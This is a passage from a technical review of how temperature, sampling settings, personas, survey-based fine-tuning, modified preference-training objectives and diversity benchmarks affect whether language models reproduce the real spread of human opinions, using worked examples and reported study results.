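The program they used to access the model allows a temperature of at most 2, which would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. Correcting the milder collapse to 92/8 in the running example took a temperature of only 6.

Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, reached more favourable conclusions about sampling and temperature. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether texts were offensive or abusive and compared its answers with the divided judgments of human annotators. They used 101 texts from each of three datasets and drew ten answers per text. The table gives the total variation distances.

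| Dataset | Written distribution | Sampled, T near 0 | Sampled, T = 0.8 | Sampled, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech about Brexit | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Abuse in conversations | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Offensive language in several domains | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

In Pavlovic and Poesio's study, the written distribution was the worst method, contrary to what Meister and colleagues found, probably because the two studies used different kinds of texts. All annotators agreed on 42% to 86% of the items in Pavlovic and Poesio's datasets. On a unanimous item, a sampler that always gives the same answer is exactly right if it picks the correct side, while a written estimate of 80/20 is off by 0.20. Pavlovic and Poesio attribute the advantage of sampling mainly to these cases. Meister and colleagues chose contentious questions, where always giving the same answer is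 a serious error.

The table gives only weak support for the paper's conclusion that higher temperatures help. The highest temperature was clearly best on the dataset with the most disagreement, made little difference on another, and was the worst setting on the third. The human proportions are also rough, because each text had only two to eight annotators.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found that a higher temperature brought a model's answers to survey questions about values modestly closer to people's answers. They gave Phi-3 Mini, a small model, ten demographic personas and 193 questions from the World Values Survey. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 reduced the average distance from the human answers from 0.235 to 0.213, though the simulated answers remained less varied than the real ones throughout. The share of replies that matched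 none of the options also rose markedly, so the researchers settled on 0.9 as a compromise. Even at 0.9, the model gave the same answer all 500 times to between 6 and 17 of the questions, depending on the persona.

Developers can achieve larger gains by tuning the settings for each task. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated nine experiments on business decisions with language models as participants. The models usually reproduced the direction of an effect, for example that sellers demand a higher minimum price when more bidders take part in an auction. They often failed to reproduce how widely people's decisions varied. Tuning the temperature and the cut-offs narrowed the gap fairly consistently, and sometimes enabled a small model to match a larger one. This tuning requires a human distribution that somebody has already measured.

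### Right totals, wrong combinations

A model could match the population's answers to every question and still misrepresent which views people hold together. Suppose the survey about the job abroad also asks who should look after frail parents, and 60% answer "the state" and 40% "the family". In this population, most people who think the woman should go also want the state to provide care. The table compares the population's combinations of views with those of a model that answers each question separately in the correct proportions.

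| Combination of views | Population | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Go, state should care | 55% | 36% |
| Go, family should care | 5% | 24% |
| Stay, state should care | 5% | 24% |
| Stay, family should care | 35% | 16% |

Both columns show 60% for going and 60% for state care, so the distance on each question is zero, but the distance between the combinations is 0.38. The model assigns almost half of the population a pair of views that only one person in ten really holds. Anyone who used the simulated answers to look for a compromise between the two camps would conclude that the camps hardly exist.

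Having the model write a distribution for each question has the same limitation. The model could instead write percentages for the four combinations of answers, but a survey of 20 two-option questions has more than a million combinations. Simulating individuals who each answer the whole survey would avoid this problem if their answers to different questions were correlated as real people's are.

Williams and colleagues tested for such patterns by calculating how strongly each pair of questions was correlated across the model's average answers for the ten demographic groups, and comparing the results with the same correlations in human survey data. Agreement was 0.158 with persona prompts, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Two random halves of the human data agreed at 0.999, so noise in the survey cannot explain the low score. A version of the model fine-tuned on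 each group's forum posts matched the totals for each question better than the personas did, but its agreement on correlations was only 0.090. If the researchers had measured only the totals, they would have recommended the fine-tuned model without reservation. Because the correlations are calculated from group averages, they do not show how views combine within a group.

Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, simulated individuals and got much better results. Each persona consists of one real person's answers to a questionnaire, for instance about personality, and the model completes a different questionnaire as that person. For each of 139 pairs of questionnaires, they correlated the scores of 40 simulated people and compared the correlation with that in a human panel of 2,058. Agreement was between 0.70 and 0.73 for three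 models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, and the simulated and human correlations had the same sign in 83% to 87% of pairs.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.158 for Phi-3 Mini, because the models are larger and whole questionnaires are less noisy than single questions. Still, a person's own answers plausibly provide more information about how their views are related than a label such as "a person aged over 45".

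Including real people's answers to a personality questionnaire in the prompt also made Llama 3.1 70B's answers more varied. The average entropy of its answers to a short questionnaire rose from 1.24 bits without a persona to 2.01 bits at the same temperature, compared with 2.20 bits for people.

A higher temperature made the combinations of answers less realistic. The researchers raised each model's temperature by 0.2 and then 0.4 above its default and measured the average error in the correlations for six pairs of questionnaires. Between the default and the highest setting, the error rose from 0.41 to 0.47 for Gemma 4, from 0.25 to 0.36 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.23 to 0.31 for Qwen 3.8, possibly because temperature adds randomness to each answer separately, which weakens the link between one answer and the next. The test covered only six pairs, and correlations among 40 people are off by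 more than 0.1 on average through chance alone, but the error rose at every step in all three models. So a temperature that improves the totals, as in the tests of Williams and colleagues, may make the combinations less realistic.

A model can reproduce a population's overall pattern while simulating individuals poorly. The correlation between a simulated person's score and the same person's real score averaged only 0.15 to 0.21, though it rose to 0.42 when Llama 3.1 received answers to 14 questionnaires instead of one. The latest of three Llama releases did worst on two of the three main measures, so newer models are not necessarily better at this.

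### Personas built from survey answers

Real survey answers can also correct a model's assumptions about countries it knows little about. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) used the ten World Values Survey items that place people on the two Inglehart–Welzel scales. They turned each of a respondent's ten answers into a sentence beginning with "You" and combined the sentences into a persona. They worded the sentences to discourage unwarranted conclusions, so that one about having voted, for example, would not suggest a passion for politics. Sentences without this precaution gave worse results.

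The researchers tested 12 models on 35 other questions from the same survey in ten countries. They drew personas from each country's respondents and averaged each model's token probabilities across the personas. The resulting national averages were closer to the real ones than those from prompts that named only the country or gave demographic details. Accuracy improved most for countries that are rare in training data, such as Ghana. It improved less for the United Kingdom because the simpler prompts already worked fairly well there.

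The simulated answers still varied too little. Raising the temperature would spread them out, but on an ordered scale it also moves the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues therefore combine temperature with a correction that keeps the average where it was:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\eta r_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the model's probability for option $k$ and $r_k$ is that option's place on the scale. The program searches for the η that keeps the average answer the same. The table shows the result for a five-point scale on which the model puts 85% of its probability on the second option.

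| Option | Original, % | T = 2, % | T = 2 with correction, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 17.4 | 24.1 |
| 2 | 85.0 | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 13.7 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| Average answer | 2.02 | 2.27 | 2.02 |

Doubling the temperature moves the average up by a quarter of a point, which could be mistaken for a change in the population's opinion. The correction removes this shift and keeps most of the extra spread. In the study, it brought the spread much closer to that of people.

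This method cannot change the 92/8 split on the question of the job abroad. When a question has only two options, the average determines the split, so a correction that preserves the average also preserves the split. On longer scales, the method still leaves a wrong average uncorrected. It also relies on real respondents for the personas and on researchers to choose the temperature that best fits human answers to the other questions.

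### A pooled guess about instant noodles

A model may have been trained on published surveys, which makes it hard to tell whether it is simulating respondents or recalling their answers. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using an unpublished experiment from 2010. In it, 52 Koreans in their twenties considered 12 promotions for instant noodles, such as a coupon or a free gift, and said whether they would buy, which of three brands they would choose and how many packs they would take.

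The researchers compared ten models with a baseline that pools all the human answers and predicts that same distribution for every promotion. For the number of packs, they measured the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and human distributions. The baseline scored 0.641 and a uniform guess scored 4.623. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 1.467, which is much better than a uniform guess but more than twice as far from the human answers as the baseline. Models that came close to the average number of packs often failed to match how much people's answers varied. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, had the smallest error in the averages, but its distance from the full distribution was 1.810.

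The pooled baseline also beat every model at predicting whether people would buy at all, and four of the ten models predicted a purchase every time. Five models beat the baseline on the choice of brand, the best with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.014, compared with 0.074 for the baseline. This is the strongest result for the models, but their prompts included each person's stated preference for the three brands in per cent, so the respondents had already supplied the most useful information.

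Asking the models to reason before answering made the distribution of their answers less like the human one. Moon and colleagues suggest that a written justification commits a model to one answer. In the nine business experiments, written reasoning helped in some cases and hurt in others, so the effect probably depends on the task.

The pooled baseline had two advantages. It used the same human answers that served as the standard, and the promotions changed people's behaviour only slightly, so ignoring them added little error. The models might do better where conditions matter more, but many value questions also show little variation between groups. If 60% of a country would advise the woman to go and the figure varies by only a few points between regions, the national figure is a better estimate for each region than a simulation that exaggerates the differences.

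### When a model's description can replace a survey

The methods that came closest to people's answers mostly used human data, as examples in the prompt, as personas or as a target for tuning. Sampling from a post-trained model does not reproduce the proportions of opinion in a population, and no general temperature setting restores them. A developer who wants distributional pluralism therefore has to take the split between going and staying from a survey or a similar record of what people think. A program can then assign stances to answers in those proportions.

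A written estimate is the best substitute when no such record exists, and its accuracy is easier to judge when expressed as the size of an equally accurate survey. On a question with four equally popular options, a random sample of $n$ people is off by about $0.69/\sqrt{n}$ on average. Claude Opus 4.6's error of 0.142 on the Pew questions corresponds to a random sample of about 24 people, or fewer if opinion is less evenly divided. That is accurate enough for testing a questionnaire or deciding which questions deserve a real survey, but not for telling a 60/40 split from an even one.

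The estimate is more likely to be this accurate if pollsters have often asked the same population similar questions. The Pew survey dates from 2019, and the models in that test were trained on text written up to 2024 or 2025, which probably included reports on American economic opinion and perhaps the survey results themselves. A developer can check the model's estimates on several questions for which that population's answers are known, and should discard them if they are no more accurate than assuming an even split among the answers. For a small religious community or a new moral question, there may be no known answers to check against. Then even a few dozen randomly chosen respondents would be more informative than the model. Quadrupling their number would halve the sampling error, but asking the model again would mostly repeat its mistakes.

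## Changing the training instead

Survey answers can supply a percentage for one question, but a developer who can change a model's weights can also train the model on them. If a model gives going a higher probability than staying, raising the temperature never reverses that order, and no sampler will draw an argument often if its probability is close to zero. Training can reverse the order and make the argument more likely. It can also change how well a model follows an instruction to argue for one side.

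### A separate weight for variety

The KL penalty in preference training combines two terms:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta H(\pi)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the assistant's answers are varied. The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is high when the assistant gives answers that are improbable under the reference model. A single β therefore sets both the reward for variety and the penalty for leaving the reference model behind. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* separates them. Its method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

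$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + \tau H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where τ is the weight on entropy (the paper calls it α). Setting τ equal to β gives ordinary preference training. If each stance has a single text and a share $p$ of raters prefer A, the odds at the optimum are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\beta/\tau} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

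The paper's theorem on majority preferences covers the case τ = β, where training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. Developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that started out equally likely, training with β = 0.1 gives that answer a probability of 99.9999%. At τ = 1, training leaves the raters' odds unchanged.

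The table shows how often the trained model recommends going, according to the formula, when the reference model recommends going 60% of the time and β = 0.1.

| Entropy weight τ | 60% of raters prefer going | 60% of raters prefer staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary training) | 98.9% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 29% |
| 1 | 61% | 41% |

In the last column, training reverses the order of the stances, which temperature could not do to the reference model. The reversal comes from the raters' preferences and happens at every τ in the table. The entropy weight only determines how large the new majority becomes.

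Even at τ = 1, the reference model has some influence. If it favoured staying by 99 to 1 and 60% of raters favoured going, only about 49% of answers would be for going. The distortion could be larger for long answers, whose probabilities often differ by far more than a factor of 99.

At a given β, the optimum of Soft Preference Learning is the optimum of ordinary training with a temperature of τ/β applied to whole answers. In the earlier example, such a temperature could undo typicality bias exactly, unlike one applied token by token. It still keeps the texts in the same order of likelihood, so if ordinary training has made the wrong text the most likely, raising τ will not change that.

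The researchers trained versions of Mistral 7B with eight ratios of τ to β, from 1 to 11, and drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They compared each of three measures of diversity with each of three measures of quality, which gives nine trade-offs. Soft Preference Learning beat ordinary training with a higher token temperature on all nine, but it beat every sampling method, including min-p, top-p and top-k, on only six.

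The results in mathematics were similar. On the hardest school-level problems, 128 attempts included a correct solution 58% of the time with Soft Preference Learning, 54% with a slightly raised token temperature and 49% with neither. Ordinary training was better on problems of medium difficulty, and on easy ones when there were few attempts. When the researchers added min-p to both methods, ordinary training did best on one set of hard problems and Soft Preference Learning on the other. Min-p, a cut-off that needs almost no extra computation, can therefore provide part of the benefit of the new objective.

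In the paper's one test on opinions, each model wrote 32 replies to each of the 60 statements in the Political Compass, an online test of economic and social views, and GPT-4o-mini rated every reply from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Soft Preference Learning at a ratio of 2 spread the ratings about as widely as ordinary training with a token temperature of 1.4, and its replies were more coherent. The paper prints one reply about class and nationality, sampled at that temperature, that breaks down into fragments of code and several languages, yet GPT-4o-mini rated it as strong agreement. Some of the spread at high temperature may therefore be noise from rating nonsense. The researchers did not compare the ratings with any population's answers, so the test shows a wider range of positions but not whether that range matches the views of a population.

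Their best results came from values of τ between β and 1, which they think may be because some of the disagreement among raters is error. Amplifying the majority corrects the mistake when a rater picks a worse reply by accident. But a single entropy weight can't treat such mistakes differently from real disagreements, so it also suppresses the minority view when raters disagree about what children owe their parents.

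### Losses that count rare examples more

Fine-tuning on example texts can also favour variety, without a reward. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues measure the result by precision and recall in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025). Precision is the share of a model's outputs that are plausible under a reference distribution, and recall is the share of the reference distribution that the outputs cover. These correspond roughly to validity and coverage, except that common answers count for more than rare ones.

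Verine and colleagues prove for a simplified model that lowering the temperature raises precision, while raising the temperature increases recall only up to a point, after which recall falls. This happens because most contexts permit very few tokens. In solutions to programming contests, the tokens that made up 90% of a strong model's probability were less than 0.1% of its vocabulary. Verine and colleagues therefore suggest training a model for recall first and lowering the temperature afterwards if precision matters more.

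One of their losses multiplies the usual penalty for each token by a power of the model's own current probability $q$ for it:

$$-\,q^{\,1-a} \log q$$

At $a = 1$ this is the ordinary loss. At $a = 1.4$, a token with probability 0.08 counts about 2.7 times as much as usual, while a token with probability 0.92 counts hardly more. The training step treats the multiplier as a constant. If training converges, the model's probabilities are proportional to the shares in the training data raised to the power $1/a$. A 60/40 split in the data becomes about 57/43, and a 92/8 split becomes about 85/15.

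The effect resembles applying a temperature of 1.4 to the data instead of to the finished model. A token that never follows a given context in the data has a share of zero there, and zero to any positive power is still zero, so the loss can flatten the differences between valid tokens without also promoting thousands of invalid ones. An older loss with $a = 0.5$ sharpens the differences instead, turning 60/40 into about 69/31.

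For story writing with Olmo 1B, another of the new losses raised recall from 8.9% to 12.6% at almost the same precision. With Llama 3.2 3B, it raised recall from 8.1% to 19.0%, but precision fell from 77.4% to 59.9%. The gain over ordinary training with a well-chosen sampling temperature can be small. On simple programming tasks, Olmo reached a recall of 47% and a precision of 20% with ordinary training and a temperature of 1.6, compared with 50% and 21% with a recall-oriented loss and a temperature of 1. Verine and colleagues also found that training was less stable with the new losses.

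None of these tasks involved values. A loss that makes minorities more common than they are in the data suits a developer who wants coverage. If the goal is proportion, the ordinary loss, at its optimum, already reproduces the proportions in the data, and the difficulty is finding data with the right proportions.

### Fine-tuning on people's answers

Ordinary fine-tuning usually trains a model on one ideal answer per prompt. Spectrum Tuning, which Taylor Sorensen and others proposed in 2025, instead trains on many valid answers. Survey data also includes how many people gave each answer.

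In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested whether such data is enough without a special loss. They fine-tuned four chat models, with two to four billion parameters each, on answers to the US General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one of the listed answers.

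They measure diversity by the chance that two independent answers to the same question agree. For a population split 60/40, this is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, and for a model split 92/8 it is about 85%. Dividing the model's figure by the human one gives 1.64. A ratio of 1 would mean equal diversity, and a higher ratio means the model's answers vary too little. The table gives the median ratio over thousands of combinations of question and group.

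| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | Election Studies | After training on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.00 to 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.99 to 1.02 |

Training on about 3,000 examples, each one person's answer to one question, brought every model within 10% of human diversity on each survey. Training on fewer could move a model further from human diversity. Qwen3.5 2B started with nearly the right diversity on the General Social Survey, but a small training set raised it to 2.22 times the human level before more data brought it back down.

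The same kind of loss removed most of Olmo 3 Think's variety, probably because only two models wrote its demonstrations, whereas thousands of people answered the surveys. Skobelev and colleagues also prove a general limit. If $p$ is the human distribution and $q$ the model's, their chances of agreement differ by at most

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

Training on a large enough sample of human answers reduces this divergence, so the gap in diversity must close as the model approaches the human distribution. The limit on the gap is often loose. For a population split 60/40 and a model split 92/8, the limit is 0.62, while the actual gap is 0.33.

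Like entropy, the chance of agreement doesn't depend on which answer is more common, so Skobelev and colleagues also measured the total variation distance between the models' answers and people's. Training reduced the median distance from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11 across models and surveys. The Qwen model that had the right diversity before training was still at least 0.32 away from people's answers, and training corrected which answers it favoured.

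These distances use all respondents, including those in the training data. For respondents whose answers the researchers had not used in training or in deciding when to stop training, the median distance after training was between 0.19 and 0.28. Much of that is sampling noise, because a typical group in the World Values Survey part of this test had only five such respondents. With five answers to a question that splits 60/40, even a perfect model would be off by about 0.17 on average. The researchers did not weight the responses to make them representative, so the models learned the opinions of those who took part.

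New respondents are an easier test than new questions. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tested one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on new questions. Jo trained it on multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and the full distribution of people's answers, and held out 15% of the 1,506 questions for the final test. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the human distributions.

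| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned model, training questions | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model, new questions | 0.13 |

Choosing the best temperature for each question requires knowing the human answers in advance, so a developer could not do it for a new question. The fine-tuned model did almost as well without those answers, and clearly better than using a single temperature for every question. This is partly because training can change how the model ranks the options.

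Jo also trained models on one topic at a time and tested them on others, such as religion, gender and the environment. Nearly every combination brought the answers closer to people's, with some of the largest gains when a model trained on politics or Covid-19 answered questions about trust in institutions. However, Jo compared these models with the original model, and a model that merely learned to spread its answers more evenly would also improve on most topics, as the result for a single temperature suggests. In the main test, Jo split the questions at random, so many of the test questions probably resembled ones in the training data.

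Open-ended answers were harder. Jo tested these with *Family Feud*, a game show based on the answers of 100 people to questions such as what people read besides books. After the model was trained on a tenth of about 8,700 questions, its total variation distance on new ones fell from 0.74 to 0.67, and the share of questions for which it found none of the human answers from about 30% to 20%. The task requires common answers of a word or two, so it is still far from writing an argued reply about an ageing father.

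Training also had side effects. The model trained on Pew questions became less accurate in nearly all the subjects that Jo reports from a general knowledge test. The one trained on *Family Feud* became more accurate on the same test, but it told jokes without punchlines and left about a third of its stories unfinished. Jo has hypotheses about these changes but could not test them. A developer would have to check the model's other abilities after every such training run, but not after changing the temperature for one kind of question.

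### Setting a target mix of stances

Survey fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce answers, including their form. A developer may want the polished replies of preference training and control only how often each stance appears. Dierking and colleagues propose an objective for this alongside their experiments on steerability. The developer chooses a target distribution $q$ over stances, and training maximises

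$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, q)$$

where $p_\pi$ is the model's own distribution over stances and κ is the weight on matching the target. (The paper uses the reciprocals of these weights, which it calls β and η.) If $p_0$ is the mix of stances that preference training alone would produce, the optimal mix is

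$$p^*(s) \propto p_0(s)^{1-w}\, q(s)^{w}, \qquad w = \frac{\kappa}{\beta + \kappa}$$

This is a weighted geometric average, and $w$ is one half when κ equals β. If the model would otherwise split 92/8 and the target is 60/40, the odds at that weight are the square root of 11.5 × 1.5, or about 4.2, which is a split of roughly 80/20. An ordinary average of the two splits would be 76/24. The table shows the results for larger weights.

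| Weight κ | Share of the target, $w$ | Go/stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 92/8 |
| Equal to β | 0.5 | 81/19 |
| 3 times β | 0.75 | 71/29 |
| 9 times β | 0.9 | 65/35 |

Counteracting a stronger collapse requires a larger κ. If preference training alone would produce a 98.9/1.1 split, setting κ equal to β brings it only to about 92/8.

As β approaches zero, ordinary preference training removes every stance except the one with the highest reward. With the extra term, a stance in the target keeps a probability above zero, because the mix approaches

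$$p^*(s) \propto q(s)\, \exp(M_s/\kappa)$$

where $M_s$ is the highest reward that any answer with that stance can earn. With a 60/40 target and a reward gap of 0.41, which corresponds to 60% of raters preferring going, κ = 1 leads to about 69/31. At κ = 0.1 the limit is 98.9/1.1, so the guarantee is worth little unless κ is large compared with the reward gap.

Dierking and colleagues also prove that the objective changes only the frequency of each stance. Among the answers for staying, the relative probabilities are exactly what preference training would have produced. This is attractive because the minority stance gets the best replies available for it. In theory, a sampling program could therefore produce the same distribution by picking "go" or "stay" with probabilities of 60% and 40%, then drawing answers until one had the chosen stance. This takes about six draws per answer with a 92/8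 model, and about 36 with a 98.9/1.1 model. Both methods need another model to identify the stance, but the training method needs it only during training, while the sampling program needs it every time somebody asks.

The practical version, called stance-distribution matching, relaxes the objective. One judge model identifies which prompts concern a value such as individualism, and another rates each sampled answer on a scale between the value's two ends. The method pools the ratings from all relevant prompts and compares the pool with the target, because estimating the mix separately for every prompt would take too many samples.

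Pooling sets a target for the mix of answers across many prompts. Suppose a model always recommends going in 60 family dilemmas and always recommends staying in 40 others. It matches a pooled 60/40 target perfectly, but everyone who asks about the job abroad gets the same answer. Dierking and colleagues argue that the mix over many prompts is the more natural aim for a deployed assistant, since few people repeat a question to see whether the answer changes. But simulating a survey requires matching the split on each question, which the pooled version doesn't control.

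The evidence so far is preliminary. In two tests with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, training made the model favour one end of the rewarded value and brought its stances on a different value closer to their target. The researchers didn't report a test like the running example, where the reward favours one stance on a value and the target protects the other stance on that same value. They also leave open whether the method preserves steerability.

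### Choosing a plan before the answer

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, try to protect the base model's variety before post-training begins. During pretraining, a short annotation before each document gives its topic, domain, main action and the people or things it mentions. The model learns to write an annotation and then a text that fits it. During post-training, it learns from the answers but receives no training signal from the annotations, so its choice of annotation should stay close to what it learned from the much broader pretraining data.

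In the best cases, diversity fell only a sixth as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. On a story-writing test, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the diversity gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. The annotations can still change even when they are protected from direct training, because the same weights produce both annotations and answers.

For the story test, Springer and colleagues measured features such as names, places, genres and cultural settings. An annotation could in principle record a stance, so that the model would first choose "stay" and then argue for it. But these results don't show that the model would choose stances in useful proportions. The method also requires changes to pretraining, so almost no one who uses a finished model can apply it.

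### When training is worth the cost

All these methods need access to training, and some need more access than companies usually offer customers. Dierking and colleagues could fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini, a closed model, with standard methods, but a new loss or a penalty on the mix of stances requires control over the training program itself. By contrast, a developer can change a sampler's settings in seconds and undo the change just as quickly.

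If a survey has already asked about the job abroad, the developer knows how opinions split and can have a program assign the stances without any training. Fine-tuning on opinions is valuable for questions that no survey has asked, but the evidence on those comes mainly from Jo's results with one small model. A developer would have to test the trained model on several questions left out of training, preferably from a different survey. Good results on individual questions still would not show that the model combines opinions as people do, because the training treats each question separately.

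A target trained into the weights can also become outdated. If support for going fell from 60% to 50%, the model would keep producing the old split until someone retrained it. It would also produce the same split for users in every country, unless it had been trained to respond to a description of the population, as in the experiments of Skobelev and colleagues.

Sampling can only draw on the variety that remains in a model after training. Springer and colleagues asked chat models to write several diverse stories in one context. This increased diversity, but the stories were still less diverse than those from the base models.

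The two approaches work best when they do different jobs. Before preference training, asking a model for several replies with diverse values can produce candidates that differ enough for raters to express a real preference. After training, the sampler's settings need to preserve the proportions the model learned. A model trained to split 60/40 between two single-token answers splits 69/31 at a temperature of 0.5 and always gives the more likely answer at a temperature of 0. A top-p cut-off of 0.6 or less has the same effect as a temperature of 0. A developer who has trained for proportions should therefore sample at a temperature of 1 without a cut-off, or measure the split again at the settings users will get.

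Another approach keeps the proportions out of the model's weights. Developers train the model to argue for either stance, for example by having it practise matching answers to perspectives, which restored steerability in Dierking and colleagues' experiment. A program then chooses the stance for each answer, using the proportions from the latest survey. If opinion moves to 50/50, the developer changes one number in that program.

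## Changing the evaluation instead

Developers compare samplers, list prompts and further training by evaluating the results, so the evaluation determines which method seems to work and which one users get. Many evaluations cannot measure variety at all. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that over 90% judge a model by a single answer or the best of several.

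### Two sets of answers under four measures

Self-BLEU, which Yaoming Zhu and others introduced in 2018, measures how varied the wording is in a set of answers. It uses BLEU, an older score for machine translation based on how many of a text's sequences of one to four words also occur in reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each answer using the other answers as references, then averages the scores. A score of 0 means the answers have no wording in common, and 1 means every answer repeats another.

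Suppose one set of answers about the job abroad varies only in wording: "She should accept the offer", "Take this job overseas", "Moving makes most sense" and "I would say yes". A second set varies only in stance, with "She should accept the offer" twice and "She should refuse the offer" twice.

Embedding distance, the distance between lists of numbers that represent meaning, depends on the embedding model. Suppose a model places any two of the reworded answers 0.2 apart and the two opposite sentences, which differ by one word, 0.1 apart. The average distance is then 0.2 in the first set and 0.07 in the second, where two of the six pairs are identical and four are 0.1 apart.

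| Measure | Only wording varies | Only stance varies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0 | 1 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Distinct answers | 1 | 2 |
| Stances covered | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The first two measures rank the set with one stance higher, and the last two rank the set with both stances higher. Embedding distance would rank the sets correctly only if the embedding model placed the opposite sentences more than 0.3 apart.

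The number of distinct answers can differ from the number of stances they cover. Four replies that each give a different reason for going are four distinct answers but cover only one stance. If all four replies instead set out both options in the same words, they count as one distinct answer that covers both stances. This matters for chat models because Lake and colleagues found that one long reply from a chat model often merges what a base model would spread over several.

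### Distinct answers in NoveltyBench

NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts that should draw different answers from different people. The researchers wrote 100 of them, which ask for random choices, facts with many right answers, creative writing or opinions. The other 1,000 come from real conversations with ChatGPT. Two answers count as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. The researchers labeled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of those pairs, after BLEU and similar scores had agreed poorly with the human labels.

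To score a model, a program goes through its answers in order and opens a new class whenever the classifier finds no match in the existing ones. The number of classes is the number of distinct answers. A second score also counts quality:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, n_i\, u_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The researchers assume that a user asks for another answer with probability 0.8 each time, so the weight $w_i$ of each answer is 0.8 times that of the one before. If four answers all have quality 8, and three are arguments for going and one is an argument for staying, the utility is 4.1 when the argument for staying comes last and 4.9 when it comes second.

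The table shows results for five of the 20 models, with ten separate draws per prompt at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Distinct answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Larger models in a family were usually less diverse, though Llama 3.1 405B gave more distinct answers than Llama 3.3 70B. On the researchers' own 100 prompts, rewording the prompt for each call or adding a standing instruction to give unique answers barely helped. When three leading models had to give a different answer each time in the same conversation, their answers were about as varied as those of eight human writers. All eight worked or studied at the same institution, so a broader group would probably have varied more.

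Low scores are hard to interpret because the classifier makes mistakes. Its accuracy on the 100 pairs held out from training was 79% according to the main text and 71% in the appendix. If it wrongly separated equivalent answers 20% of the time, at random, a model that gave ten equivalent answers would still score about 2. Such mistakes are probably rarer when the texts are nearly identical, but the difference between scores of 1.8 and 2.3 may still have little to do with content. The count also doesn't reflect proportions, since ten answers contain two classes whether they are split 9/1 or 5/5.

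### Viewpoints that people recognise as their own

Measuring coverage of viewpoints requires first finding out which viewpoints exist. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,200 people chosen to represent the US population. Their 60 questions include one close to the running example, whether children should look after their parents in old age. For each of three questions, participants wrote their own view and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' replies represented it. They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

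An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group stands for one viewpoint. The groups seem to reflect real differences, since participants approved of 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. A reply covers a viewpoint if the group gives it an average rating of at least 4. A model's score is the share of viewpoints its reply covers, averaged over the questions.

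The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean that every group felt represented. The score rises to 0.69 if a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models covers it, according to the study's 2025 preprint. Almost a third of the viewpoints were therefore missing even from the pooled replies.

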